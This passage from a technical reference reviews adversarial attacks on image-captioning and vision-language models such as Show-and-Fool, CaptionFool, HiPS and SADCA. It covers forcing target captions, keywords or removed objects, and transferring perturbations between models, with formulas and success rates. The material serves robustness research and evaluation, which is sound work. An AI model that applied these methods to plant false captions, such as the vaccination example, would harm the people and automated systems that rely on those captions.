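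Schlarmann and Hein attribute the difference between the two sentences to length, which is probably only part of the explanation. As this reference's own rough check, suppose each word had the same, independent chance of coming out right. A success rate of 51.66% for four words would then imply 0.5166², or about 27%, for eight words, but the actual rate was 4%. In the setting with altered examples, the same calculation predicts 74%, but the actual rate was 23%. Words in a sentence aren't independent, but a language model that has written "severe side" should be likely to write "effects" next, so the dependence ought to help the longer sentence. Something else about the vaccination sentence probably makes it hard, such as how unlikely the model is to begin a caption that way. Two sentences are too few to separate length from difficulty, which would take several targets of each length.

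Computing each target caption's loss on the unaltered images gives a simple measure of its difficulty before the attack. The higher this loss, the more the attack has to reduce it. Reporting the initial loss next to the success rate would make tests with different targets easier to compare.

The targets Chen and colleagues used were easy in this respect, because the model had already generated each of them for another picture. Many were probably also sentences from its training data. Vinyals and colleagues found that 80% of their model's captions repeated training captions with a large beam, and 60% with a smaller one. Such targets are suitable for testing whether the picture controls the caption, but they are less informative about an attacker who wants a particular message and can't choose a sentence because it is easy to produce.

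Xu and colleagues tried target captions in styles that captioning models rarely write. Of the three models they attacked, only *Show, Attend and Tell* produced a passive sentence, and none produced a target with an attributive clause (one that describes a noun, as in "a man who is holding a bat"). They conclude that these models are less flexible in style than people. However, they tested only a couple of examples, and a failed attack doesn't prove that the model cannot write the sentence, since the search may have missed a perturbation that works.

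Optimising the decoder's input feature vectors directly, with no limit on their size, can separate these explanations. If the decoder still doesn't write the target, it probably can't produce that sentence, and a failed attack on the image is no evidence about the encoder's robustness. If it does, the obstacle is the encoder, the perturbation budget or the search. This check matters most for older or smaller captioning models.

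### One patch pattern for every picture

All the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each picture. *CaptionFool* (2026) instead computes one universal perturbation for a given target and applies it to any picture. It attacks BLIP with access to the model's weights. BLIP divides a 384 by 384 pixel picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The attack finds the patches that most often receive high attention from the model across a batch of Flickr photographs, and changes only those. It then adjusts their pixels for 150 steps to lower the loss on the target over the whole batch. A second, much smaller loss term increases the model's attention to the altered patches.

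The paper reports average success rates of 94% to 96% with 7 of 577 patches altered, depending on the list of target words. For eleven everyday and unusual words, such as "balloon", "dough" and "eschew", the average was 94% on 50 COCO images that the attack had not used. The choice of word mattered more with fewer patches. With three patches, the attack succeeded on 80% of images for "bottle" and 10% for "wires". The paper gives the three-patch average as 52%, but the eleven rates it lists average 46% by our calculation.

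The attack alters only about 1.2% of the patches but can change them drastically, whereas a 1/255 budget lets every pixel change slightly. Seven patches contain 5,376 colour values, and if each moved across its whole range, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation would be 73, compared with at most 2.6 for a 1/255 perturbation on a picture of the same size. (We calculated these figures for this reference, and the actual perturbations may be smaller.) The paper says that limiting the number of patches keeps the change hard to see, yet it also describes the result as noisy patches that resemble a damaged sensor. A person looking at the picture would probably notice them, but an attacker may not care if the target is an automated system and nobody checks the picture.

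The success rate isn't comparable with Show-and-Fool's 95.8% either. Every target has the form "a picture of a …", so only the last word or two changes. The paper doesn't define success exactly, but one of its example captions, "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", contains the word "bottle" without matching the target sentence. A caption therefore probably counts as a success if it mentions the word, which makes this closer to a keyword attack.

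Under that criterion, unaltered pictures need checking as well, because BLIP may mention a cake or a bottle without any attack if the picture shows one. Each such picture among the 50 tested would add two percentage points to the success rate. The paper says that its everyday words don't occur in COCO's training captions, but this is doubtful for at least "cake", because the COCO-trained model that Chen and colleagues attacked described an untouched photograph as "A cake that is sitting on a table."

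## Forcing keywords, fixed positions or missing words

Many attackers don't need an exact caption. Someone who wants a search engine to list a photograph under "dog" needs only a caption that contains the word, and someone who wants to hide the dog needs only a caption that leaves it out. These goals are stricter than that of an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any false caption, but looser than that of a whole-caption attack, which must produce one specific sentence.

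Each goal can be defined as the set of captions that would satisfy it. "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee" satisfies a goal of producing exactly that sentence, but also the looser goals of including the keywords "dog" and "frisbee" or having "dog" as the second word. Any perturbation that meets the strict goal also meets the looser ones, so a looser goal never needs a larger perturbation. If an attack does worse on the looser goal, the result reflects a weakness in its search and isn't evidence that the model is robust.

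### Keywords anywhere in the caption

Chen and colleagues built a keyword version of Show-and-Fool. For each keyword Kⱼ, it uses the margin from the whole-caption loss but takes the minimum over all positions t in the caption:

minₜ max{ −κ, (highest zₜ(v) among all words except Kⱼ) − zₜ(Kⱼ) }

The total loss is the sum of the keyword losses. Because each keyword's loss is a minimum over positions, the attack promotes that keyword only at the position where it is closest to being the top-scoring word.

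A keyword attacker doesn't know the final sentence in advance, so the attack has no target caption to use as the decoder's earlier words. It therefore starts by giving the decoder the model's caption for the unaltered picture. After every five steps, it captions the altered picture and uses that caption instead.

The refresh matters because each word affects the ones after it. Suppose the input is "A cake that is sitting on a table", and the attack makes "dog" the top-scoring word at position 2 and "frisbee" the top-scoring word at position 8. The model will now begin with "A dog", but "frisbee" scored highest when the words before it described a cake, so a new caption has to be generated to see whether it still does.

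Two keywords can also compete for one position. In this invented example, the keywords are "dog" and "cat", and the table gives the loss for each at two positions:

| Position | Highest logits | Loss for "dog" | Loss for "cat" | Loss for "cat" with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | dog 7.0, cat 6.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 | very large |
| 5 | a 8.0, cat 4.9, dog 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Without a correction, both minimums fall at position 2 and the total loss is 0, which suggests the attack has nearly succeeded even though the model can write only one word there. The caption will begin "A dog" and may never mention a cat. Chen and colleagues call this keyword collision. They address it with a gate that replaces the other keywords' losses with a very large number wherever one keyword is already the top word. The minimum for "cat" then moves to position 5, and the attack starts raising "cat" there.

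In their best-known example, the picture shows a cake and the keywords are "dog", "cat" and "frisbee". The attack changed the model's top caption from "A cake that is sitting on a table" to "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee." The second-ranked caption for the altered picture left out the cat, and the third replaced the frisbee with a toy. The attack succeeded by the paper's criterion, which counts only the top caption, but a small change in decoding might have removed a keyword from that caption.

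For the main test, Chen and colleagues drew the keywords from the model's caption for another, random picture, leaving out words such as "a" and "the". They ran the attack with the margin loss above and with a version based on log-probabilities:

| Goal | Success, margin loss | Mean ℓ2 norm | Success, log-probability loss | Mean ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 | 99.2% | 1.311 |
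| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 | 96.9% | 2.023 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 | 95.7% | 2.120 |
| Whole caption | 95.8% | 2.213 | 95.4% | 1.858 |

With either loss, forcing two or three keywords took larger perturbations on average than forcing a whole caption. An attacker could have used the caption that supplied the keywords as an exact target, so the extra size probably comes from the search. The decoder inputs are fixed in a whole-caption attack, while the keyword attack has to adjust to a new sentence every five steps. An attacker who wants two or three keywords may get a smaller perturbation by writing a plausible sentence around them and targeting that sentence.

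When the three-keyword attack with the margin loss failed, the caption usually contained some of the keywords. At c = 1, 72.4% of the failed captions had at least one keyword and 34.5% had two. At c = 10,000, the shares rose to 100% and 58.6%, but the perturbations were almost twelve times as large. By this reference's own arithmetic, the percentages exactly fit a group of 29 pictures, so one picture shifts them by more than three points.

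Chen and colleagues don't report how often the keywords appear in captions of unaltered pictures. As with *CaptionFool*, some one-keyword successes may therefore have needed no attack. A tester can exclude these cases by choosing only keywords that are absent from the unaltered picture's caption.

Keywords can also be used to rescore failed whole-caption attacks. *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (2021) counts a failed attack as successful if the generated caption contains the words that appear both in the target caption and among an image classifier's top three predictions. Looser criteria can raise success rates considerably. At the paper's smallest budget, 31.9% of attacks produced the exact target, while 71.3% passed a METEOR threshold of 0.15. Readers should therefore check whether a keyword success rate comes from an attack designed for keywords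 or from relaxed scoring of another attack.

### Words at fixed positions

Xu and colleagues let the attacker fix the words at some positions and leave the others free. A target might be "a ___ riding a ___ on the beach", where each gap takes exactly one word. They treat the free words as hidden variables, so the probability of the partial caption is the sum of the probabilities of all complete captions that fit it.

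The number of captions in that sum grows quickly with the number of gaps. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, one gap allows 10,000 captions and three gaps allow a trillion, each with its own probability and gradient. Xu and colleagues keep only the three most probable words for each gap, which leaves 27 combinations for three gaps.

Their first method maximises this total probability, minus a penalty on the size of the perturbation. It uses generalised expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

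1. Hold the picture fixed and estimate how probable each word is in each gap.
2. Hold those estimates fixed and change the pixels to raise the average log-probability of the completed captions, weighted by the estimates.

Their second method adapts the support vector machine, a technique that separates the right answer from the strongest wrong one by a margin. It fills the gaps with the most probable words to complete the target caption. It then searches for the rival caption with the highest score, which is the caption's log-probability plus 1 for every fixed word it gets wrong. The attack changes the pixels to raise the target's log-probability relative to the rival's, and the added points make it continue until the target is clearly more probable.

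The two objectives can give different results. Suppose twenty captions fit the partial target, each with a probability of 3%, and one caption that doesn't fit has a probability of 10%. The fitting captions total 60%, so the first objective looks nearly satisfied. But a decoder that returns the single most probable caption will return the one that doesn't fit. Only the second objective accounts for this, because it compares individual captions.

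Xu and colleagues tested both methods on 5,000 targets per model. They made each partial target from a whole caption, either by freeing one to three words or by keeping only one to three fixed. They also kept the first word fixed in every target, since it is nearly always "a". The table gives the share of targets for which every fixed word appeared in its place. EM stands for expectation-maximisation and SVM for the support vector machine.

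| Target | *Show, Attend and Tell*, EM | *Show, Attend and Tell*, SVM | *Show and Tell*, EM | *Show and Tell*, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free words | 99.3% | 98.1% | 44.0% | 49.2% |
| One free word | 91.5% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 58.1% |
| Two free words | 75.9% | 84.7% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Three free words | 56.0% | 75.3% | 34.1% | 39.8% |
| One fixed word | 89.1% | 85.0% | 46.1% | 28.7% |
| Two fixed words | 86.2% | 73.1% | 42.5% | 21.2% |
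| Three fixed words | 89.2% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 22.7% |

On *Show, Attend and Tell*, the first method's success rate falls from 99.3% to 56.0% when the attacker leaves three words of the target caption unspecified. This drop can't reflect the model's robustness, because the partial targets came from the same captions as the full ones. Every image that produced its full caption also matched all the partial versions of it, so reusing those images would have achieved at least 99.3% success however many of the three words were left unspecified.

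Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to uncertainty, because the model may put various words in a gap and each choice affects the fixed words after it. Their formulas suggest another cause, which is that both methods fill the gaps from left to right using only the earlier words. For a picture of a cake and the target "a ___ riding a wave", the first guess for the gap will probably be "cake", and the attack then has to make "riding" likely after "a cake". An attacker can avoid this by filling the gaps with sensible words before starting.

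The second method did better with two or three free words on all three models tested. On the one trained by reinforcement learning, it reached 76.0% with three free words, compared with 51.8% for the first method. This is consistent with the difference between total probability and the single best sentence. But that difference doesn't explain all the results, because the first method was ahead on the two models in the table when only a few words were fixed. Xu and colleagues don't say which method is better, because both depend on settings that they didn't tune for each case.

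*Show and Tell* was much harder to control, as in the whole-caption tests, probably because its decoder receives the image features only before the first word. If so, late words should be the hardest to force, and success did fall with position, both for single fixed words and for whole captions. But the main paper reports success by position only for *Show and Tell*. If late words were also harder to force on *Show, Attend and Tell*, part of the fall would need another explanation, such as the greater variety of words late in a sentence.

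### Removing a word and keeping the rest

To remove an object from the caption, an attacker needs the reverse of the keyword loss. Show-and-Fool takes a minimum over positions because a keyword appears if it is the top-scoring word at any one of them. Removing the word means preventing this at every position, so a removal loss has to target the position where the word is strongest. If the rest of the caption also breaks down, the attack has changed more than the attacker intended and is easier to notice.

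Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Image Captioning Towards Accuracy-Preserving Target Words Removal*, trained a noise generator to remove target words from a caption while keeping the rest accurate. Their loss has a term for each of these goals and a noise-filtering term. On two captioning models, the attack removed 93.8% and 91.9% of the target words, while the captions kept 97.3% and 97.4% accuracy on the remaining content.

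Daw, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding-in-Plain-Sight (HiPS) Attack on CLIP for Targetted Object Removal from Images*, show what happens without one half of such an objective. They computed perturbations on CLIP and tested them on CLIP-Cap, a captioning model that joins CLIP's image encoder to the language model GPT-2. Each of their 50 COCO pictures had two main objects, one to hide and one to keep. One version of the attack uses the objects' names, and maximises

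λ₂ × (similarity of the picture to the kept object's name) − λ₁ × (similarity to the hidden object's name)

The other version replaces the names with the original caption and one edited by hand to leave out the object. Setting λ₁ or λ₂ to zero removes half of the objective.

| Objective | Object hidden | Other object kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, only push away from the hidden object | 90% | 78% | 72% |
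| Names, only pull towards the kept object | 76% | 100% | 76% |
| Names, both | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| Captions, only pull towards the edited caption | 66% | 100% | 66% |
| Captions, both | 90% | 98% | 90% |

Pulling the image towards the edited caption works poorly on its own because the edited caption is nearly the same as the original, so the image already matches it fairly well. Pushing the image away from the original caption gives the attack its direction.

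The combined objectives probably help, but the difference between 94% and 76% is only nine of the 50 pictures. Daw and colleagues also report results for each attack's best settings, apparently chosen on the same pictures. They give no rates for unaltered pictures, where CLIP-Cap may sometimes have left out the object anyway. Such omissions can't explain most of the success, though, because a single-step attack hid the object in only 38% to 40% of captions.

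The success rate also misses some kinds of damage because it depends on whether the caption contains a word that matches or closely resembles each object's name. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that a caption can pass with broken grammar or with a new object that isn't in the picture. The version based on names had the higher success rate but often produced ungrammatical captions, so the version based on captions may be better for an attacker who wants to avoid notice.

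Removal doesn't fit the division into untargeted and targeted attacks. The attacker doesn't choose the new caption but doesn't accept just any false one either, and success depends on what the original caption said. The labels Daw and colleagues use illustrate the difficulty: "targeted" for the version that only pushes the object away, and "untargeted" for the version that only preserves the other object. A tester should instead state which parts of the caption must change and which must stay, and report how often both conditions hold for the same picture.

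An attack can also be selective about which pixels it changes. Kwon and Kim (2022), in *Restricted‐Area Adversarial Example Attack for Image Captioning Model*, add noise to only one area of the image to make the model misinterpret the image. This doesn't ensure that any part of the caption stays the same, since a change in one corner can alter the whole sentence.

### Swapping one object for another

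The standard untargeted scores barely change when an attack makes a precise edit. If an attack changes "A man holding a dog on a beach" to "A man holding a cat on a beach", the new caption has a BLEU-1 of 0.875 against the old one (this reference's own calculation). By that measure the attack almost failed, even though the new caption is false and nothing in its wording would make a reader doubt it.

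*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) changes one word of a caption by targeting a whole caption that differs from the clean one only in that word. The attack alters the picture's colours or textures instead of adding small noise, and the paper presents it as a proof of concept. Targeting a whole caption works only if the attacker can write it out in full, which is impractical when a vision-language model may answer many different questions about the picture.

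*Replace-then-Perturb* (Jang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) uses an edited picture as the target. In one example, a program finds the outline of an apple and another paints a baseball in its place. The attack then perturbs the original photograph until the features of each patch resemble those of the same patch in the edited picture. The edited picture keeps the books and pencils that surrounded the apple, so the target features represent them too.

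The older method in the comparison moves the picture's overall vector towards the vector of the words "a baseball", without considering the surroundings. In one example, the attacker wanted LLaVA-1.5 to mistake a number for a safety helmet. With the older method, the model reported the helmet, but it also reported a head when asked which part of a person was visible.

To measure this, Jang and colleagues wrote 1,001 questions about 100 pictures. For 499 of them, the answer should change with the object, and for the other 502 it should stay the same. Five vision-language models answered the questions for the original and the edited pictures. An attack scores a point if LLaVA's answer is at least as close to the answers for the edited picture as to those for the original, by majority over the five models. These are the scores with BLEU as the measure of closeness:

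| Attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the new object's name | 43.5% | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| Towards the edited picture, same optimiser | 38.3% | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Towards the edited picture, improved loss | 45.7% | 76.8% | 79.4% |

The improved loss also pushes the features away from those of the original picture, and random flips, rotations and resizing are applied during the search. Most of the gain at a perturbation limit of 16/255 comes from this loss. With the same optimiser, targeting the edited picture worked hardly better than targeting the object's name at 16/255, and worse at 4/255.

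The scores are hard to interpret as success rates. A tie counts as a success, so an answer that shares no words with either reference succeeds under BLEU. The weakest attack in the comparison scored 31.3% at 4/255, and an unaltered picture might not score much lower. All nine scores in the table are multiples of 1/499, after rounding, so they appear to cover only the questions whose answers should change (this reference's own inference). If so, they measure how well the attack made the model describe the new object, and testing whether the rest of the description stayed the same would require the other 502 questions.

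## Transfer between captioning models with public weights

An attacker who can't read the victim model's weights can compute the perturbation on another model, the surrogate, and hope that the altered picture also fools the victim. Researchers often test this on victims with public weights. They ignore those weights while computing the perturbation, but can later use them to attack the victim directly and compare the results.

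### Running the test

A transfer test takes five steps:

1. Caption every unaltered picture with both models.
2. Compute the perturbations on the surrogate and save the altered pictures as ordinary image files.
3. Caption the saved files with the surrogate, to confirm that the attack worked there.
4. Caption the same files with the victim, using the victim's own resizing and prompt.
5. Compare the victim's new captions with its old ones or with human references and, if the attack was targeted, with the target captions.

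In the third step, Chen and colleagues tested on the victim only the pictures that had produced the exact target caption on the surrogate, so their transfer rate is a share of those pictures rather than of all the pictures attacked. If an attack works on 80% of pictures on the surrogate, and half of those also fool the victim, the transfer rate is 50% but the attacker's overall success rate is 40%.

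Exact match is too strict for the victim's captions, because two models often describe the same unaltered picture in different words. For one photograph, *Show and Tell* produced "A man riding a snowboard down a snow covered slope", and *Show, Attend and Tell* produced "A man is snowboarding down a snow covered slope." In one attack, the target was "A cat laying in a sink in a bathroom", and the victim generated "A cat is sitting in a bathroom sink." A reader would call that a success, but it isn't an exact match, and its BLEU-4 against the target is 0 (this reference's own calculation).

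### How far the target caption carried over in 2017

Chen and colleagues therefore made three comparisons, with *Show and Tell* as the surrogate and *Show, Attend and Tell* as the victim:

- The victim's new caption against its caption for the clean picture. A low score means that the attack changed the caption.
- The victim's new caption against the target. A high score means that the target carried over.
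- The two models' captions for the same clean picture against each other. This measures how far their wording differs without any attack.

The third score is an approximate ceiling for the second, because even if the victim described the target scene as well as the surrogate did, it would probably word the description differently. The second score could still exceed the third, since a simple target sentence might be easier to reproduce than the average caption.

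The table gives the BLEU-4 scores for five of the nine settings. c is the weight of the loss relative to the size penalty, and κ is the lead that each target word must reach. The last column, calculated for this reference, shows how far the target score had risen from 0.066 towards the ceiling of 0.352. The starting value of 0.066 is the lowest score against the clean captions, and it stands in for the score of an unrelated caption.

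| c | κ | Mean ℓ2 norm | Against the clean caption | Against the target | Progress to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.27 | 0.203 | 0.109 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.47 | 0.077 | 0.198 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10.95 | 0.068 | 0.240 | 61% |
| 10 | 10 | 15.76 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 21.78 | 0.066 | 0.245 | 63% |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the last row that the perturbations are highly transferable, because the target score is close to the ceiling. The score is 0.245 and the ceiling is 0.352, so "close" overstates the result. The same calculation gives between 63% and 65% for all six metrics they report. If every new caption either matched the target as well as the two models usually match each other or was unrelated to it, roughly two in three would be matches, which is still a strong result when the target is a whole sentence.

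But it required much larger perturbations. The mean norm in the last row is about ten times the 2.213 needed for a direct attack on *Show and Tell*. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that size would change each colour value by about 5.4 out of 255, so it couldn't fit within a 4/255 budget (this reference's calculation). Chen and colleagues call the distortion acceptable, but they don't report testing it with viewers.

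With c at 1,000, perturbations with a mean norm of 10.95 transferred nearly as well as the largest ones, which had a mean norm of 21.78. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since the setting with c = 10 and κ = 10 produced large perturbations that transferred poorly. The paper doesn't explain why.

The margin κ probably helps because the target words' leads shrink on the victim. A word that leads by 10 on the surrogate may still lead slightly on the victim, while one that leads by 1 may fall behind. Chen and colleagues found that the log-probability loss, which has no margin setting, transferred less well. Their comparison was unfair because it used the margin loss at its largest perturbations, but the conclusion also holds at similar perturbation sizes. The log-probability loss reached a BLEU-4 of 0.207 against the target at a mean norm of 10.88, while the margin loss reached 0.240 at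 10.95.

The two models were also closely related. Both used the Inception-v3 convolutional network as their encoder and were trained on COCO captions. Their encoder weights differed because of fine-tuning, which suggests that both started from the same pretrained network. The victim added attention and took its features from an earlier layer of the network. The experiment therefore shows that a targeted caption can transfer despite a different decoder and some retraining of the encoder. It doesn't support the paper's broader suggestion that the choice of convolutional network makes little difference, because both models used the same one.

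The result for a third model, NeuralTalk2, is ambiguous. At a mean perturbation norm of 38.01, the paper reports a BLEU-4 of 0.440 "between the original and transferred adversarial captions". The target carried over very well if "original" means the adversarial captions on *Show and Tell*, but the attack changed little if it means the captions of the clean pictures. The paper gives no ceiling for the score with this pair of models.

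### Exchanging pictures between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA

OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 offer a cleaner test of how a shared encoder affects transfer, because they share little apart from CLIP's ViT-L/14. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann and colleagues ran untargeted attacks at 4/255 on each model and tested the resulting COCO images on the other. The table shows the CIDEr scores.

| Pictures | Captioned by OpenFlamingo | Captioned by LLaVA |
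|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.7 | 115.5 |
| Altered using OpenFlamingo | 1.1 | 25.5 |
| Altered using LLaVA | 8.3 | 3.1 |

Adversarial images made using LLaVA reduced OpenFlamingo's captioning score by about 90%, and those made using OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's by about 78% (percentages calculated for this report). An attacker who has either model can therefore damage the other's captions nearly as much as by attacking it directly.

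The attack may understate how well perturbations can transfer. To save time, it stopped optimising a picture once the surrogate's caption scored below a threshold, which happened for many pictures. Continuing past that point might improve transfer, as the larger margins did in 2017.

The effect nearly vanished when the victim had a robust encoder, meaning one trained on adversarial images. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced CLIP's encoder with four robust versions. Two were trained with FARE, a method that keeps the encoder's features for altered pictures close to CLIP's features for the originals. LLaVA with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scored 108.8 on the adversarial pictures made using OpenFlamingo and 102.4 on unaltered pictures.

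In *Robust CLIP*, 14 of the 16 transfer scores with robust encoders are higher than the same model's clean score, although an attack shouldn't improve captions. The likely reason is that the clean scores cover all available pictures, while the attacks used a random sample of 500. Scores can depend heavily on the choice of sample and other details of the set-up. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) reports a clean score of 117.26 for LLaVA with the same FARE encoder on its own 500 COCO pictures. A fall of several points could therefore go unnoticed in *Robust CLIP*. Scoring the clean and altered versions of the same pictures avoids this problem.

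A model that resists a transferred attack can still be vulnerable to a direct one. When Schlarmann and colleagues directly attacked LLaVA equipped with this FARE encoder, its score fell to 40.9.

### The same language model with different encoders

*Robust-LLaVA* makes the opposite comparison, testing transfer between four models that share a language model but have different encoders. Two use the ordinary CLIP encoder and the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. The other two use ViT-H and ViT-G, larger robust encoders trained on adversarial images at a much greater scale. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO for untargeted attacks at 8/255.

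| Encoder used for the attack | Victim with CLIP | Victim with FARE | Victim with ViT-H | Victim with ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered pictures) | 126.49 | 117.26 | 108.43 | 110.40 |
| CLIP | 1.95 | 114.07 | 108.35 | 109.75 |
| FARE | 44.90 | 19.13 | 105.25 | 104.55 |
| ViT-H | 111.79 | 96.62 | 44.13 | 95.12 |
| ViT-G | 113.79 | 100.19 | 93.09 | 46.57 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that transfer depends mainly on the encoder and that a shared language model doesn't help. The low scores on the diagonal, where surrogate and victim are the same model, support this. When the two models differed, most victims kept over 80% of their clean score.

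Their further claim, that attacks transfer well between models with CLIP-type encoders, holds in only one direction. Adversarial images made on the FARE model lowered the CLIP model's score to 44.90, or to 88.83 at the smaller budget of 4/255. Images made on the CLIP model hardly affected the FARE model at either budget, even though FARE started from CLIP's weights and its training kept it close to CLIP's features.

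A plausible explanation is that an attack on ordinary CLIP relies on tiny pixel patterns that FARE no longer responds to. An attack on FARE has to disturb features that FARE still uses after robust training, and CLIP uses many of those too. If so, a robust version may be the better surrogate for an attacker who doesn't know which version of CLIP the victim contains, although it takes a larger budget.

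The claim that ViT-H and ViT-G transfer strongly to each other has even less support. At 8/255, images made on ViT-H lowered the score by 13.8% with ViT-G and by 17.6% with FARE. Images made on ViT-G lowered it by 14.1% with ViT-H and by 14.6% with FARE (percentages calculated for this reference). These results show no advantage for transfer between ViT-H and ViT-G.

CLIP is the only ordinary encoder in the matrix, so every transfer between different encoders involves at least one robust encoder. The low transfer from CLIP could therefore come from the victims' robustness rather than from the change of encoder. Separating the two explanations requires testing transfer between two ordinary encoders with different weights.

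### From ALBEF to BLIP

Several papers have tested attacks that use ALBEF as the surrogate and BLIP as the victim, two models that were trained separately. The surrogate doesn't need to generate captions, because the attacker only has to separate a picture from its descriptions, and ALBEF matches pictures with texts.

*Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SADCA, the attack behind the strongest of these results. SADCA moves the picture's vector away from those of its own captions and, with less weight, towards those of 20 unrelated captions. It keeps changing words in the picture's captions, so the vector has to move away from several wordings. At each of its 50 steps, it also works on ten randomly cropped and transformed copies of the picture. This variety should make the perturbation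 depend less on peculiarities of ALBEF.

Yu and colleagues tested another attack designed for text and image retrieval. They report the same clean scores as Li and colleagues and used the same budget of 8/255, so both papers' results can go in the same table.

| Attack | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Share of CIDEr retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 133.3 | 100% |
| SGA | 28.0 | 91.4 | 69% |
| DRA | 27.2 | 88.3 | 66% |
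| SA-AET | 21.0 | 65.7 | 49% |
| Yu and colleagues | 18.1 | 56.3 | 42% |
| SADCA | 17.4 | 50.3 | 38% |

The last column was calculated for this reference. An attack can therefore do serious damage without a shared encoder. The choice of attack matters more when the encoders differ, since SADCA lowered CIDEr by about twice as much as SGA. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025) reports smaller gains over SGA on the same two models, between 2.5% and 6.5% depending on the metric.

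Part of SADCA's advantage over the older attacks probably comes from extra computation. The original versions of SGA, DRA and SA-AET ran for 10 steps. In a text retrieval test with ALBEF as the surrogate, SA-AET fooled other models 69.74% of the time on average, and SADCA 88.35%. With 50 steps and a standard set of image transformations, SA-AET reached 83.85%, closing about three quarters of the gap. The captioning comparison includes only the original version of SA-AET.

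Universal perturbations seem to transfer less well. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests perturbations computed on Flickr30k images with CLIP or ALBEF against BLIP's captioning of COCO images. All the methods compared were notably less effective on captioning than on retrieval. The paper attributes this to differences in data, architecture and training objective, all of which changed at once in its test.

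### What a shared encoder explains

In these experiments, a shared encoder predicts transfer well but is not required for it. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA share an encoder, and attacks transfer easily between them at 4/255. ALBEF and BLIP have different encoders, but the best transfer attacks still removed about 60% of BLIP's CIDEr score, using twice the budget and methods designed for transfer. *Robust-LLaVA* changed the encoder while keeping the attack, budget and language model fixed, but CLIP was its only ordinary encoder, so the effect of switching between two ordinary encoders is uncertain.

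*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) suggests one reason why attacks transfer less well when the encoder changes. In its comparison, many regions of a picture were important to one encoder, while only a few patches were important to another. A perturbation that works mainly through regions important to the first may have little effect on the second. The patches important to an encoder on its own also differed from those LLaVA relied on to write its answer. An attack on the encoder alone may therefore focus on the wrong patches even when the target uses the same encoder. The attacks transferred between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA avoided this problem because they were computed through the whole surrogate, including its language model.

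### Transferring a chosen sentence

All the results above since 2017 concern damage. A low CIDEr score doesn't tell the attacker whether a particular message would carry over.

Targeted attacks probably transfer less well than untargeted ones, since forcing a chosen sentence is already much harder in a direct attack. An untargeted perturbation can lose much of its effect on the victim model and still produce a wrong caption, while a targeted one fails under exact matching if a single word differs from the target.

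In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reran an attack that makes a model produce a chosen text whatever question the user asks about the picture. They count a targeted attack as successful only if the model produces the exact text. The attack worked across prompts, but they found that its dependence on a single surrogate model limits its transfer to other models. The main alternative is feature-matching attacks, which move a picture's vector towards a target's. In the LLaVA tests described earlier, these attacks rarely produced text with the meaning the attacker intended.

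Transferring one concept is easier than transferring a whole sentence, particularly if the attacker doesn't need to keep the perturbation small enough to hide. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) describes visible logos designed to make image classifiers name a chosen object. When captioning models received the same pictures, the object appeared as part of the scene in about 30% of captions for ordinary photographs and 41% for infrared ones.

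Testing whether targeted attacks transfer between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, in both directions, would be more informative. Direct attacks at 4/255 made each model write "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" for most or all of the tested pictures. Giving the pictures that fooled one model to the other would show how often the target caption still appears when the language model changes but the encoder stays the same.

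## Attacks on captioning models whose weights are hidden

Companies that sell access to a captioning model usually keep its weights secret, so an attacker can't compute the gradient of the caption loss. The attacker often doesn't know which image encoder the model uses either. Most attacks on such models therefore target image features instead of the caption. The attacker changes the picture until a public image encoder gives it features like those of another scene, then sends it to the captioning model and checks whether the caption describes that scene.

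### From the label to the features

Attacking the encoder's predicted label works badly, as Chen and colleagues found with *Show and Tell*. The decoder receives a feature vector from a layer below the label, rather than the label itself, and that vector can still encode most of the original scene after the label has changed.

*Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* matches the whole feature vector instead. The attacker picks a target picture and trains a network to generate a perturbation that minimises

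‖f(x + δ) − f(target picture)‖²

where f gives the features from a hidden layer of the encoder. A caption depends on the picture only through these features. If two pictures had identical features, any decoder with fixed settings would write the same caption for both, so the attacker doesn't need to know the decoder. In practice the match is only approximate.

The table compares both approaches on *Show and Tell*. For feature matching, the new caption had to be identical to the model's caption for the target picture.

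| Attack on the encoder | Success criterion | Success | Mean ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, first attack | Caption fits the label | 22.4% | 2.87 |
| Wrong label, second attack | Caption fits the label | 34.5% | 15.60 |
| Feature matching, smallest setting | Identical caption | 31.9% | 1.76 |
| Feature matching, second setting | Identical caption | 47.7% | 2.95 |
| Feature matching, largest setting | Identical caption | 64.1% | 6.56 |

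Feature matching succeeded about twice as often under a much stricter criterion, with perturbations of nearly the same size (2.95 and 2.87). The paper's comparison gives a success rate of 66.7% for the largest setting, but its detailed results list 66.7% for *Show, Attend and Tell* and 64.1% for *Show and Tell*.

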